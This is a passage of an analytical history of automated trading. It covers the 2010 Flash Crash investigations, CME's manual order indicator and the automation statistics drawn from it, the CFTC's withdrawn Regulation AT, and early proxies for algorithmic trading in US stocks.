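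The model explains the algorithm's pace better than it explains the price. Between 2:32 and the pause at 2:45:28, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute. After trading resumed, it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, at well over 6,000 a minute, while prices rose. Its effect on the price depended on how many buyers were willing to hold the contracts, and far more were willing after the pause.

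A price limit would have stopped the program during the fall, and a cap on contracts per minute would have slowed it. The exchange could not see the 9 percent rule or the lack of a price limit in the orders it received.

### Sorting 15,000 accounts

Investigators could study the E-mini in unusual detail because all of its trading took place on one exchange. CME gave the CFTC an audit trail with identifiers for the accounts behind each trade, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and the sequence of trades within each second. It also showed which side's order was already in the book.

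The accounts were not labeled by type of trader. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues inferred the types from the accounts' behavior. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report used an early version of their analysis for part of its coverage of the E-mini, so the two works do not independently confirm each other.

The researchers began with traders who buy and sell all day without building up large positions, whom they called intraday intermediaries. An account had to pass three tests over May 3 to 5, the three days before the crash:

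- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the days.
- Its net position at the end of the day, divided by the number of contracts it traded that day, averaged no more than 5 percent, ignoring whether the position was long or short.
- Its position during the day stayed close to its closing position. For each day, the researchers took the difference between the two at the end of each of 405 minutes, divided it by the day's volume, and calculated the square root of the average squared result. The three-day average of this figure could be no more than 0.5 percent.

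An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day would have had to end each day within about 500 contracts of where it began. During the day, its position would typically have had to stay within 50 contracts of its closing level.

About 200 accounts a day met these tests. The researchers called the 16 with the most trades High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They chose 16 partly because trading volume dropped sharply between the 16th and 17th accounts. Accounts in both groups kept their labels on May 6 regardless of how they traded that day. Otherwise, an account that abandoned its usual strategy during the crash would have dropped out of the group the researchers were studying.

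They reclassified every other account each day. Small Traders traded fewer than 10 contracts. Fundamental Buyers and Fundamental Sellers traded at least 10 and ended the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15 percent of their volume. The rest, including many arbitrageurs, were Opportunistic Traders.

| Type of account | Accounts, May 3–5 (daily average) | Share of volume, May 3–5 | Accounts, May 6 | Share of volume, May 6 |
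|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 15 | 34.2% | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 189 | 10.5% | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,013 | 11.9% | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,088 | 12.1% | 1,276 | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 3,504 | 30.8% | 5,808 | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,065 | 0.5% | 6,880 | 0.3% |

The High Frequency Traders' share of volume fell on the day of the crash, although the number of contracts they traded rose by more than three-quarters, because total volume more than doubled. Opportunistic Traders accounted for almost half of that increase. Someone looking only at the daily share might have concluded that fast traders mattered less on May 6 than on May 5. The daily share also doesn't show that they did about half the trading during one 14-second period.

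The table also doesn't show what share of trading was automated. Under the researchers' definitions, Fundamental Sellers include both execution algorithms selling for mutual funds and people who sold large positions by hand. Many arbitrageurs were also automated. Because the researchers used a cutoff of 16 accounts, their High Frequency Traders category may cover only some of the strategies that others call high-frequency trading.

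### Whether the fast traders changed their behavior

The researchers then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second. They estimated how much the group bought or sold when the price changed by one tick (a quarter of an index point, worth $12.50 a contract), while accounting for earlier price changes and the group's existing position. They also tested whether that relationship changed as prices fell on May 6 and as they recovered. Adding each estimated change to the ordinary relationship gives the following figures for a one-tick rise within the same second:

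| Contracts bought (+) or sold (−) per one-tick rise | Outside the crash | As prices fell | As prices recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | +31 | +33 | −9 |
| Market Makers | −15 | −1 | −1 |

When prices fell by one tick, High Frequency Traders normally sold in the same second, and they kept doing so at almost the same rate during the crash. Market Makers normally bought when prices fell, but during the crash their same-second response almost vanished. This seems to have been partly a delay, since their holdings became more closely related to price changes a second earlier.

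Kirilenko and colleagues found no statistically significant change overall in the High Frequency Traders' pattern as prices fell. There could still have been a moderate change, because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds and the same-second estimate has a margin of error of about 14 contracts in either direction. The statistical model explains only about 2 percent of the second-to-second variation in the group's holdings. The researchers had to combine accounts to protect confidentiality, so the group's total would not show whether one firm withdrew while another traded more.

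On ordinary days, too, these traders often bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell. From May 3 to 5, they accounted for 34 percent of aggressive buying (buying that traded against waiting orders) at the best offer price. Their share was 58 percent in the last 100 contracts before that price rose and 15 percent in the first 100 at the new price. This is consistent with a strategy of trading against waiting orders whose prices are out of date. The pattern was weaker on May 6, when their share was 39 percent just before a rise and 27 percent overall.

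High-frequency traders may have worsened the crash even if their trading pattern did not change, because a strategy that does little harm in a market full of buyers can make a fall worse when there are few. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published abstract includes only the finding that their trading pattern did not change.

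The size of the positions is stronger evidence. The High Frequency Traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, close to the 35,000 that the mutual fund's algorithm sold in the same period. The two groups of intermediaries had never taken on anything near that amount, and Opportunistic Traders absorbed most of the excess selling.

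### What the reconstruction took

The agencies published preliminary findings on May 18, 12 days after the crash. By then, investigators knew that about 250 firms had traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and they had noticed one that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. They had therefore already isolated the important order in the futures market. The full report is dated September 30, 147 days after the crash. The Brady task force had been given 60 days to investigate the 1987 crash.

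When the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), their staff still had data to collect and validate. Stock trading was harder to reconstruct because each exchange, dark pool and brokerage firm kept its own records. No regulator had one file that followed an order from the customer through the broker to every venue. Staff had to gather the records separately, make them comparable and interview trading firms about why they had stopped trading. The SEC proposed a combined audit trail for stocks that month.

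Even the E-mini data that Kirilenko and colleagues used covered only completed trades. The researchers could measure what each account bought and sold, but not how it might have influenced other traders with orders that it canceled.

### One order among thousands

In a statement issued after the joint report, CME Group objected to the emphasis on one customer. It argued that the customer's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million and less than 9 percent of trading while the order was active. It also said that the sale was a legitimate hedge, that the program sent the order in small pieces, that other traders did not know its total size, and that more than half of it executed as the market rallied.

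That last point is correct, and it is hard to explain by the size and speed of the order alone. The percentages are less persuasive, because volume counts every transfer between fast traders, but somebody still had to hold the contracts at the end. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts look very large next to the net imbalance of 33,944, but thousands of other investors were also buying and selling, so nobody can assign the whole imbalance to it.

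The market data company Nanex offered another defense of the seller, arguing that the algorithm had never sent orders that would trade immediately, so it had waited for buyers and had not chased the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen weakened this argument considerably when they found that about half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately, and half were limit orders.

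### The spoofing case

When the joint report appeared, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* said there had been no market manipulation. In April 2015, the US Justice Department and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of manipulating the E-mini on May 6 and many other days. The main charge was spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they execute, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand.

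Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders a few ticks above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. The CFTC alleged that on May 6 he ran it for more than two hours before the sharpest fall, keeping nearly $200 million of sell orders in the order book. At that day's prices, this was somewhat under 4,000 contracts. Other traders could see those orders and might have lowered their prices or withdrawn their bids. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

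Navinder Sarao's guilty plea established that he had broken the law, but not how much he had contributed to the crash. He switched his spoofing program off at about 2:40, before the worst of the fall, and his spoofing on other days had produced no similar crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the entire order book to the millisecond, including canceled orders. They judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. The CFTC alleged only that he contributed to an imbalance in the order book that in turn contributed to the crash, which was a narrower claim than many headlines made.

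Sarao may well have made a thin market a little thinner, but the evidence that he did much more is weak. The case also shows that the kind of record investigators use greatly affects what they can find. A study of completed trades would have missed nearly all of the orders at issue.

### The dispute over order-flow toxicity

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that order flow (the stream of orders and resulting trades) had become "toxic", or dangerous for market makers, well before 2:32. If most active orders are on the same side, the people sending them may know something the market maker doesn't. A market maker who keeps trading with them is likely to lose money, and leaves the market once the expected losses are large enough.

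Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts. It uses price changes to estimate how much of each bucket came from active buyers and how much from active sellers. A bucket with 700 contracts of buying and 300 of selling has an imbalance of 400 out of 1,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over a run of recent buckets, typically 50. The three researchers found abnormally high VPIN values in the hours before the crash and suggested that regulators could use the measure as a warning.

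Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. They attributed most of its apparent predictive power to its mechanical link to trading intensity. VPIN is calculated by inferring buying and selling from price changes, so heavy trading with large price moves can raise it even if actual buying and selling are fairly balanced.

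Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied that their critics had tested different versions of VPIN from the one they had proposed. The objection has some merit, since the size of the buckets and the method of classifying trades both affect the result. But that sensitivity is also a weakness in a warning system, because a regulator needs a measure whose main result holds under any reasonable method of calculation. Simpler measures, such as recent volatility, were also available. The dispute gives little reason to trust VPIN as an alarm, though it does not undermine the general idea that market makers withdraw when they expect to lose to better-informed traders.

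### Broken links between markets

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Both products track the S&P 500, and arbitrage normally keeps their prices in line.

That link gives a seller of futures access to buyers of stocks, because an arbitrageur who buys futures from the mutual fund's algorithm sells SPY to someone who wants the stocks. If arbitrageurs stop, perhaps because they doubt the prices on their screens or fear that one half of the trade will fail, the algorithm can sell only to people who want futures, and the same order moves the price much further. This would help explain why the algorithm could sell faster after the pause without pushing prices down again, as buyers returned to the E-mini itself.

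Some of the account data seem to support the opposite view. Kirilenko and colleagues found that Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess futures, and thought many were probably selling stocks at the same time. Both views could be right if arbitrage spread the selling to stocks for most of the fall and failed near the bottom. The E-mini trade records alone can't confirm this. They give the order of trades within each second but the time only to the nearest second, so they can't show whether a futures trade came before or after an SPY trade in the same second.

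## Labelling automated orders in futures markets, 2011 to 2019

The researchers who sorted the E-mini accounts after the Flash Crash had to infer each account's type from how it traded. On June 5, 2011, thirteen months after the crash, CME Group began requiring every order on Globex to carry the manual order indicator, which labels the order as manual or automated. Anyone with access to CME's records could then count automated orders directly.

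The label is also known as Tag 1028, after its number in FIX, a standard format for trading messages. In 2012 it took two values, Y for manual and N for automated. For the first 16 months it was what CME called a business requirement. In *Regulation 40.6(a) Rule Certification* (2012), a filing to the CFTC, CME lawyer Sean Downey explained that CME wanted the label in its rulebook so that its market regulation staff could punish inaccurate labels and use accurate ones when looking for disruptive trading. CME notified users on September 20, 2012, and the rule took effect on October 8.

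### What counts as automated

Under the notice, an order is manual only if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the matching engine at once. An order is automated if a computer generates it, routes it without human intervention, or manages its submission. The first four cases below come from the notice, and the last follows from its definitions.

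| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| A person types in an order and sends it whole | Manual |
| A person types in an order, and an execution algorithm feeds it to the market | Automated |
| A program generates and sends the order | Automated |
| A person enters one order by hand, and spreading software sends a related one | First order manual, second automated |
| A person types in an order that a model suggested | Manual |

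Spreading software helps a trader buy one contract and sell a related one, such as crude oil for delivery in two different months. The trader may enter the first order by hand and let the software send the second when the first trades. If each order is for 10 contracts, this single plan adds 10 to the manual total and 10 to the automated total.

The second case probably affects the statistics more. A fund manager who sells 500 gold contracts in one typed order adds 500 to the manual total. If the manager sends the same order through an execution algorithm, all 500 count as automated.

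### Who answers for the label

Most traders reach Globex through a clearing member, a firm that guarantees their trades. The 2012 rule made clearing members responsible for the compliance of the customers to whom they gave access. Clearing members had to tell these customers about the label and check with them that they were filling it in correctly. A wrong label could lead to disciplinary action, including a penalty without a full hearing.

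By September 2020, CME Group's published version of the rule held clearing members specifically responsible for four fields, including the manual order indicator. Clearing members also had to act if they knew, or should have known, that a customer was filling in required fields inaccurately.

Clearing members must keep a record of every message for five years, or make sure that someone else does, and produce it when CME asks. The record includes the label as the trader's system sent it, so comparing it with CME's copy would reveal a label that changed on the way to the exchange, but not one that was wrong from the start.

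One rule makes some labelling errors easier to find. Each order carries an ID for whoever sent it. A team running an automated system may share an ID for its automated orders, but anyone on the team who enters an order by hand must use a personal ID. A manual label under a team ID is therefore clearly an error. To find other errors, CME's staff would presumably have to look for implausible behavior, such as one trader sending dozens of supposedly manual orders a second. Neither the 2012 notice nor the 2020 one describes such a test or gives an error rate.

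The published data allow a partial check of the labels. In the E-mini S&P 500 between 2016 and 2018, Haynes and Roberts found that waiting orders filled within a tenth of a second made up 10.7 percent of all buying and selling. Orders labelled automated accounted for 10.2 percentage points of that, and orders labelled manual for 0.5. Some manual orders belong in this group, because a fast program can trade against a person's order as soon as it arrives. Such a lopsided split would be expected if most labels were right, but it wouldn't reveal a modest error rate.

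### The automated share of CME volume

Haynes and Roberts published a first study of CME's transaction data in March 2015 and updated it in 2017 and 2019. Their data begin on November 1, 2012, about three weeks after the label became enforceable, and run to October 31, 2018. A change in the official definition can't explain the trend, because CME kept the same notice in force throughout that period and replaced it only in January 2020, with *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019).

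The 2015 study covered two years and found that automation rose in almost every contract. The 2019 update compared the next two two-year periods, each starting in November and ending in October. The table shows the percentage of volume that was automated in each product group. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the paper's whole-market figures.

| Product group | Nov. 2014–Oct. 2016 | Nov. 2016–Oct. 2018 | Change in points | Group's share of all volume, 2016–18 |
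|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7 | 84.4 | +1.7 | 6.4 |
| Equities | 71.6 | 73.7 | +2.1 | 16.4 |
| Interest rates | 66.8 | 71.2 | +4.4 | 48.4 |
| Energy | 57.5 | 66.5 | +9.0 | 16.2 |
| Metals | 54.1 | 67.6 | +13.5 | 4.0 |
| Agriculture | 48.5 | 55.5 | +7.0 | 8.5 |
| Whole market (arithmetic) | 65.4 | 70.2 | +4.8 | 100 |

In their 2017 update, quoted by Markets Media, Haynes and Roberts predicted that automation would keep growing, especially in products where it was still fairly low. This prediction was largely correct over the next two years. The three groups with the lowest shares gained the most, though metals started higher than agriculture and still gained more.

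Metals had the largest increase but contributed only about 0.4 points to the market-wide rise, because few of the contracts traded at CME are for metals. Interest-rate products contributed about 2 points. Volume is the number of contracts traded, regardless of their value, so the market-wide figure mostly follows interest-rate products, which make up nearly half of all contracts.

The increase for energy also combines two changes: more automation on the electronic platform and a shift of trading onto it. The percentages are shares of all trading, including trades that the parties negotiate privately or make in a pit, and in energy those trades fell from 11.2 to 6.8 percent of volume. On the electronic platform alone, the automated share rose from 64.7 to 71.4 percent, so about a quarter of energy's nine-point increase came from trading that moved onto the platform. The automated share of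 electricity futures was zero in both periods because every trade took place off the platform.

### Who was on each side

Both orders in a trade carry the label, so Haynes and Roberts could divide volume into trades between two automated orders, two manual orders, or one of each. The table shows five of their contracts, and each cell gives the figure for 2014–16 followed by the figure for 2016–18.

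| Contract | Automated share | Both automated | Mixed | Both manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 45.7 → 52.5 | 23.1 → 29.0 | 45.1 → 46.9 | 27.1 → 20.4 |
| Crude oil | 60.4 → 69.4 | 38.1 → 49.9 | 44.5 → 39.0 | 14.2 → 9.0 |
| 10-year Treasury note | 67.9 → 72.7 | 48.0 → 54.9 | 39.7 → 35.5 | 8.7 → 6.4 |
| E-mini NASDAQ 100 | 77.1 → 74.0 | 60.1 → 54.4 | 33.9 → 39.1 | 5.2 → 5.8 |
| Japanese yen | 87.1 → 88.6 | 77.7 → 80.0 | 18.8 → 17.1 | 2.9 → 2.3 |

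Haynes and Roberts noticed that mixed trading fell in most products but barely changed in agricultural ones. They suggested that a relatively high percentage of manual traders in those markets might have switched to automated systems and called for more research.

Random pairing may explain most of the difference. If orders meet at random and a fraction *p* of them are automated, mixed trades make up 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the total. This share peaks at 50 percent when *p* is one half and changes little near that point. Corn's automated share passed one half, so the formula predicts almost no change in mixed trading, from 49.6 to 49.9 percent. Crude oil's automated share was already above one half, and the formula predicts a drop from 47.8 to 42.5 percent, about as large as the actual drop. Farm products may have been at an earlier stage of the same shift toward automation.

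The NASDAQ contract was the only one of the 19 leading products whose automated share fell. Most of the shift from fully automated to mixed trades took place in the first half of 2017. Total volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts, and multiplying it by the shares shows that automated volume still grew by about 26 percent, while manual volume grew by about 50 percent.

The opposite happened in the E-mini S&P 500, where the automated share rose from 70.3 to 72.9 percent but automated volume fell by about 7 percent, because total volume fell from 891 million to 795 million contracts. In both contracts, judging by the share alone would give the wrong answer about whether automated volume rose or fell.

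The participation rate for the NASDAQ contract fell by only half a percentage point, from 94.0 to 93.5 percent, because most of the additional manual orders traded against automated ones.

Two-year averages can also hide a change of direction. In crude oil and the E-mini S&P 500, trading between two automated orders declined during 2016–18, even though the average for those years was higher than for the previous two years. Haynes and Roberts left the cause of the decline for future study.

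The automated share also followed a shorter cycle, tied to contract expiry. Before a contract expires, investors who want to keep their position must move it to a later contract, usually through a spread trade that sells the expiring contract and buys the later one. Spread trades in the E-mini S&P 500 were far less automated than outright trades (32 against 77 percent), so the contract's automated share dipped predictably at these times. A regulator who compared an ordinary week with an expiry week could mistake this temporary dip for a trend.

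The gap was smaller where spreads made up more of ordinary trading. In crude oil, trades between two spread orders accounted for almost half of electronic volume. The same calculation, applied to the published pairings, gives an automated share of about 65 percent for those trades and 76 percent for trades between two outright orders.

### Large accounts and small ones

Haynes and Roberts also sorted accounts by size, calling an account large on any day when it made up at least 0.5 percent of a product's volume. In the E-mini S&P 500, 424 accounts qualified at some point between 2016 and 2018. On the days they qualified, they made up more than half of all volume, and about 93 percent of their trading was automated, compared with about 47 percent for the many smaller accounts.

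This concentration makes the count sensitive to a few firms. If one account made up 5 percent of volume and its software had the wrong default setting, the automated share would be off by 5 percentage points.

Account size is also a clue to the large increase in metals. In gold, automated trading by large accounts rose from 33.7 to 50.4 percent of all volume, while automated trading by small accounts fell from 19.4 to 17.3 percent. (The earlier figures appear in the copper row of the paper's list of individual contracts, apparently by mistake, since its other tables put gold's automated share at about 53 percent in 2014–16.) The increase therefore doesn't seem to come from thousands of small investors adopting execution algorithms. However, some accounts may only have grown past the 0.5 percent threshold, and a large account can belong to a market maker, a fund using an execution algorithm,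 or a firm whose program chooses its own trades, all of which send the same N with their orders.

### Counting transactions

A second CFTC group, the Market Intelligence Branch, published a study in March 2019. It examined 30 futures contracts from January 2013 to December 2018 and found that automation had increased in all the markets it covered (CFTC, 2019). It counted transactions, regardless of their size, whereas Haynes and Roberts had counted contracts traded.

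The two methods give noticeably different shares for automated trading. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reported the branch's figures as 91 percent for currencies and more than two-thirds for livestock, while Haynes and Roberts found 84.4 and 59.5 percent. The periods and contracts differ, and trade size may also contribute to the gap, since the branch found that automated orders were smaller than manual ones. If trade size were the only reason for the gap in currencies, the average automated trade would be a little under 60 percent as large as the average manual one.

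Gizmodo described the 91 percent as trading with "nary a human involved," but the label also covers every order that a person chose and an execution algorithm carried out. In September 2013, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler had also mentioned trading "without human involvement" shortly before saying that electronic trading made up more than 91 percent of the futures market (*Chairman Gary Gensler's Statement of Support Concept Release on Risk Controls*, 2013). His figure covered all trading on screens, including orders that people typed in. By 2016–18, about 96 percent of CME volume was electronic, and manual orders accounted for 26 of those 96 percentage points.

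The branch also compared automation with volatility and found that automation rose steadily each year, but the volatility of end-of-day prices did not follow the same trend. This is some evidence against the idea that more automation makes prices swing more from day to day. The evidence is weak because economic news and interest rates also affect volatility, and six years is a short period in which to separate their effects from those of automation. End-of-day prices also leave out movement within the day, so they would barely reflect a crash like that of May 6, 2010, when prices recovered much of their fall before the close.

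The branch also found that automated orders are almost always limit orders. This is less reassuring than it may sound after a crash in which a program sold without a price limit, because a limit order protects its owner only while the limit stays the same. A program that lowers its limit each time the market falls can keep selling at ever lower prices using only limit orders.

The CFTC does not appear to have published an automated share for the whole futures market for any period after October 2018. The branch's data end only two months later and cover selected contracts. CME should have been able to calculate later figures, because the label was still compulsory and CME said that its September 2020 notice changed nothing of substance. Those figures would still exclude futures traded on other exchanges, notably those of Intercontinental Exchange, CME's main American rival.

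### Regulation AT

While its economists were counting automated orders, the CFTC was trying to learn more about the programs behind them. It asked for public comment in 2013, and in November 2015 the commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Certain automated trading firms would have had to register with the agency even if they held no customers' money, keep the source code of their trading programs, and hand it over on request, without a subpoena. The proposal would also have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to apply pre-trade risk limits.

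This would have brought the CFTC much closer to measuring delegated authority. Registration would have produced a list of firms, and source code would have shown which decisions a program could make. Exchanges would also have had to review trading firms' risk-limit settings and get inadequate ones corrected. Together, the code and settings would have covered most of what the manual order indicator leaves out.

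CME had reported no substantive opposition when it put the label in its rulebook, but Regulation AT met considerable opposition. The CFTC received 54 comment letters, which included objections to registration, the three levels of limits and, above all, the source code provision. It received 19 more letters after a public roundtable in June 2016, all of which expressed concern.

The commissioners approved a revised version in November 2016, by two votes to one. It reduced the three levels of risk limits to two and dropped the requirement that firms file annual reports. A new volume threshold, described in Reed Smith's *Futures & Derivatives Law* (2017), would have exempted smaller firms from registering. The agency could still have obtained source code without a subpoena, but only after a majority vote of the commissioners.

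J. Christopher Giancarlo, who cast the vote against, gave his reasons in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice* (2016). He wrote that the CFTC could already subpoena source code when it suspected misconduct, and that a subpoena lets the owner challenge the scope and timing of the demand. The new procedure would be no faster, he argued, because both required a vote of the commissioners. He also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe. It had not promised to inspect code at the owner's premises or to return it afterward, and its servers had crashed in a cyberattack the week before.

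His point about speed is good when the agency is investigating a particular firm. Subpoenas are much less suited to routine supervision, where a regulator wants comparable information from every firm before anything goes wrong. The security objection was more practical, and the CFTC could have answered part of it by writing those protections into the rule.

Other objections would have remained. Many firms rented trading software from outside suppliers, and the revised rule made the firms responsible for handing over code they didn't control. Exchanges said they lacked the technical ability to judge whether a trading firm's limits were set correctly, although reviewing those limits would have been the most direct check on how much authority the programs had.

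The revised proposal came out days before the 2016 presidential election. Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017, and the rule went no further. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. They rejected registration for firms that handled no customers' money, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required controls.

Heath Tarbert, by then the CFTC's chairman, argued that the proposal wrongly assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, since a person who mistypes an order can also disrupt a market. He also objected that it would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while technology kept changing. The CFTC instead proposed three broad principles that would require exchanges to take reasonable steps against disruptions from any electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and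 report significant disruptions. These principles would not give the agency information about what individual programs were allowed to do.

Dan Berkovitz, one of the two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal, conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest worth keeping. The other, Rostin Behnam, argued that mandatory limits could have prevented a surge of messages in Eurodollar futures, CME's busiest interest-rate contract, in September and October 2019. The volume of data reportedly rose tenfold, and CME increased its penalties for excessive messages and began cutting off repeat offenders. A supporter of the withdrawal could have cited that response as evidence that exchanges were managing such risks themselves. The automated share of trading volume would have been little help in spotting the surge, because canceled orders add nothing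 to volume.

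## Measuring automated trading in stocks, 2011 to 2026

American stock orders carried no public equivalent of CME's manual order indicator, and traders sent them to many exchanges and private venues. Outsiders could count the messages on an exchange but could not tell who had sent them or whether the sender was a person or a program. Researchers therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as the volume of messages, the names of firms known to trade at high speed, or how long orders stayed in the book. These methods produced different results, sometimes from the same data. Regulators in Europe, the United States, India and China were building records that identify the trader or the algorithm.

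### Messages per dollar traded

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, built a proxy for algorithmic trading from the NYSE's record of electronic order submissions, cancellations and trade reports. The proxy left out orders that floor brokers handled by hand and quotes from specialists, the dealers who ran trading in each stock. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011, but the figures here come from the 2008 drafts.

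For each stock and day, the measure is:

A = −(dollars traded ÷ 100) ÷ number of messages

If investors trade $1 million of a stock and the exchange records 400 messages, that is $2,500 of trading per message, and A is −25. If the messages double to 800, A rises to −12.5. Because of the minus sign, a higher A means more algorithmic activity.

For the largest fifth of NYSE stocks, message traffic grew from about 35 messages a minute in early 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005, while the dollar value traded per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100. Trading costs also fell over this period, but that is weak evidence that automated trading lowered them. In the monthly data, a stock's spread was usually narrower when A was higher, but after changes common to the whole market were removed, the spread tended to be wider when A was higher.

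The study used a change at the NYSE that increased algorithmic trading in some stocks before others. Until 2003, clerks working beside the specialists typed in each stock's best bid and offer, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the electronic order book changed. Trading programs could now detect an unusually wide spread almost at once and offer a better price. The NYSE switched over six large, active stocks on January 29, 2003, more than 200 others in the next two months, and all the rest on May 27.

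On any day that spring, then, some stocks had autoquote and others were still waiting. Hendershott and colleagues followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003 and estimated this equation:

L = α + γ + βA + δX + ε

Here L is a stock's trading cost on one day, α is that stock's usual cost, γ is the day's effect on all stocks, X stands for other influences such as volatility, and ε is what remains unexplained. The researchers used only the variation in A that autoquote's arrival predicted, so β should show the effect of additional algorithmic trading on costs rather than the effect of costs on algorithmic trading.

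They measured costs in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the share price. The quoted half-spread is half the gap between the best bid and offer. The effective half-spread is how far the price an investor got was from the midpoint of that gap. It is the sum of what the other trader would keep after closing the position at the midpoint five minutes later and how far the midpoint had moved against that trader by then.

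| Effect of a $100 fall in trading per message, in basis points | Largest fifth of stocks | Second-largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted half-spread | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Effective half-spread | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Part kept by the trader who posted the price | +0.35 | +0.76 |
| Part lost when the price moved | −0.53 | −1.07 |

In the largest stocks, the arrival of autoquote itself lowered the effective half-spread by 0.17 basis points, or about 5 percent of its 2001–05 average. That saves less than $8 on an order for 10,000 shares at their average price of $45.90. The number of shares on offer at the best prices also fell, by about 4 percent for each $100 decrease in trading per message, though this was small compared with the narrowing of the spread. In the three groups of smaller stocks, the effects on spreads were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

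The third row of the table surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected competition among programs to reduce what market makers earned. The programs seem to have lost less to better-informed traders because they updated old prices faster, and they kept some of the savings. The researchers suggested that the best programs may have had few competitors at first because rival programs took time and money to build.

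This is good evidence that autoquote made large stocks cheaper to trade. It is weaker evidence that algorithms were the reason, because people also received fresher quotes, and if they used them to compete harder, the estimated effect of algorithms would include theirs. Messages rose by about 50 percent in the most active fifth of stocks, and the researchers reasonably doubted that people could have caused such a large increase. This shows that algorithms responded to autoquote, but it doesn't rule out a smaller response by people that also affected prices.

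The proxy has more serious problems as a measure of how much trading was automated. No value means "all automated," so nobody can convert it into a percentage. It also can't rank stocks by how automated their trading was. Smaller stocks had fewer dollars of trading per message, which makes them look more automated than large ones, but market participants at the time thought algorithms mattered more in large, active stocks.

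The proxy also rises when existing programs send more messages, even if their authority hasn't changed. The researchers were content with this because they wanted to measure the intensity of algorithmic trading as well as its spread to new users.

High-frequency firms differ widely in how many orders they send per trade. In ESMA's data on European stocks, Bouveret and colleagues found that the median high-frequency firm sent about 18 orders per trade, but a quarter of the firms sent about 3 or fewer and another quarter sent 64 or more. A cutoff on orders per trade high enough to exclude ordinary brokers would therefore miss many high-frequency firms. It would also include some execution algorithms, which can send many orders per trade.

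Later researchers learned more from the messages by studying their pattern. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) linked successive submissions, cancellations and executions into chains that probably came from one program. They also found regular rhythms in NASDAQ's message traffic, which they attributed to execution algorithms working for customers. They treated very fast reactions to market events as the mark of high-frequency firms. These distinctions help to separate the two kinds of program, but they still depend on guessing a sender's purpose from the timing of its messages.

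### The 26 firms

With a list of firms, researchers can calculate a percentage without making that guess. NASDAQ gave academics data on trades on its exchange in 120 stocks, half listed on NASDAQ and half on the NYSE. For each trade, the data showed whether the waiting order and the arriving order each came from one of 26 firms that NASDAQ had classified as high-frequency traders.

*High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) reports that NASDAQ chose the firms using its knowledge of its customers and an analysis of their trading. The exchange considered how often a firm switched between owning a stock and owing it during the day, how long its orders lasted, and how many orders it sent for each trade.

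Jonathan Brogaard had used the same list as a doctoral student. In the November 2010 draft of *High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Market Quality* (Brogaard 2010), he reported that the 26 firms took part in 68.5 percent of the sample's dollar volume. He estimated that high-frequency traders took part in 77 percent of the dollar volume of all US stocks. But Hirschey (2013), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, put high-frequency traders at only 40 percent of NASDAQ volume in 2009.

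Most of the difference comes from how the figures are calculated. Brogaard's headline figures are participation rates, which include every trade with a high-frequency firm on at least one side. He also published the percentage of trading in which these firms supplied the waiting order and the percentage in which they sent the arriving order. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

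| Percentage of | At least one side | Waiting order | Arriving order | Both sides | Share of all buying and selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar volume | 68.5 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 15.4 | 42.0 |
| Trades | 73.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 18.5 | 46.2 |
| Shares | 71.6 | 47.3 | 38.4 | 14.1 | 42.9 |

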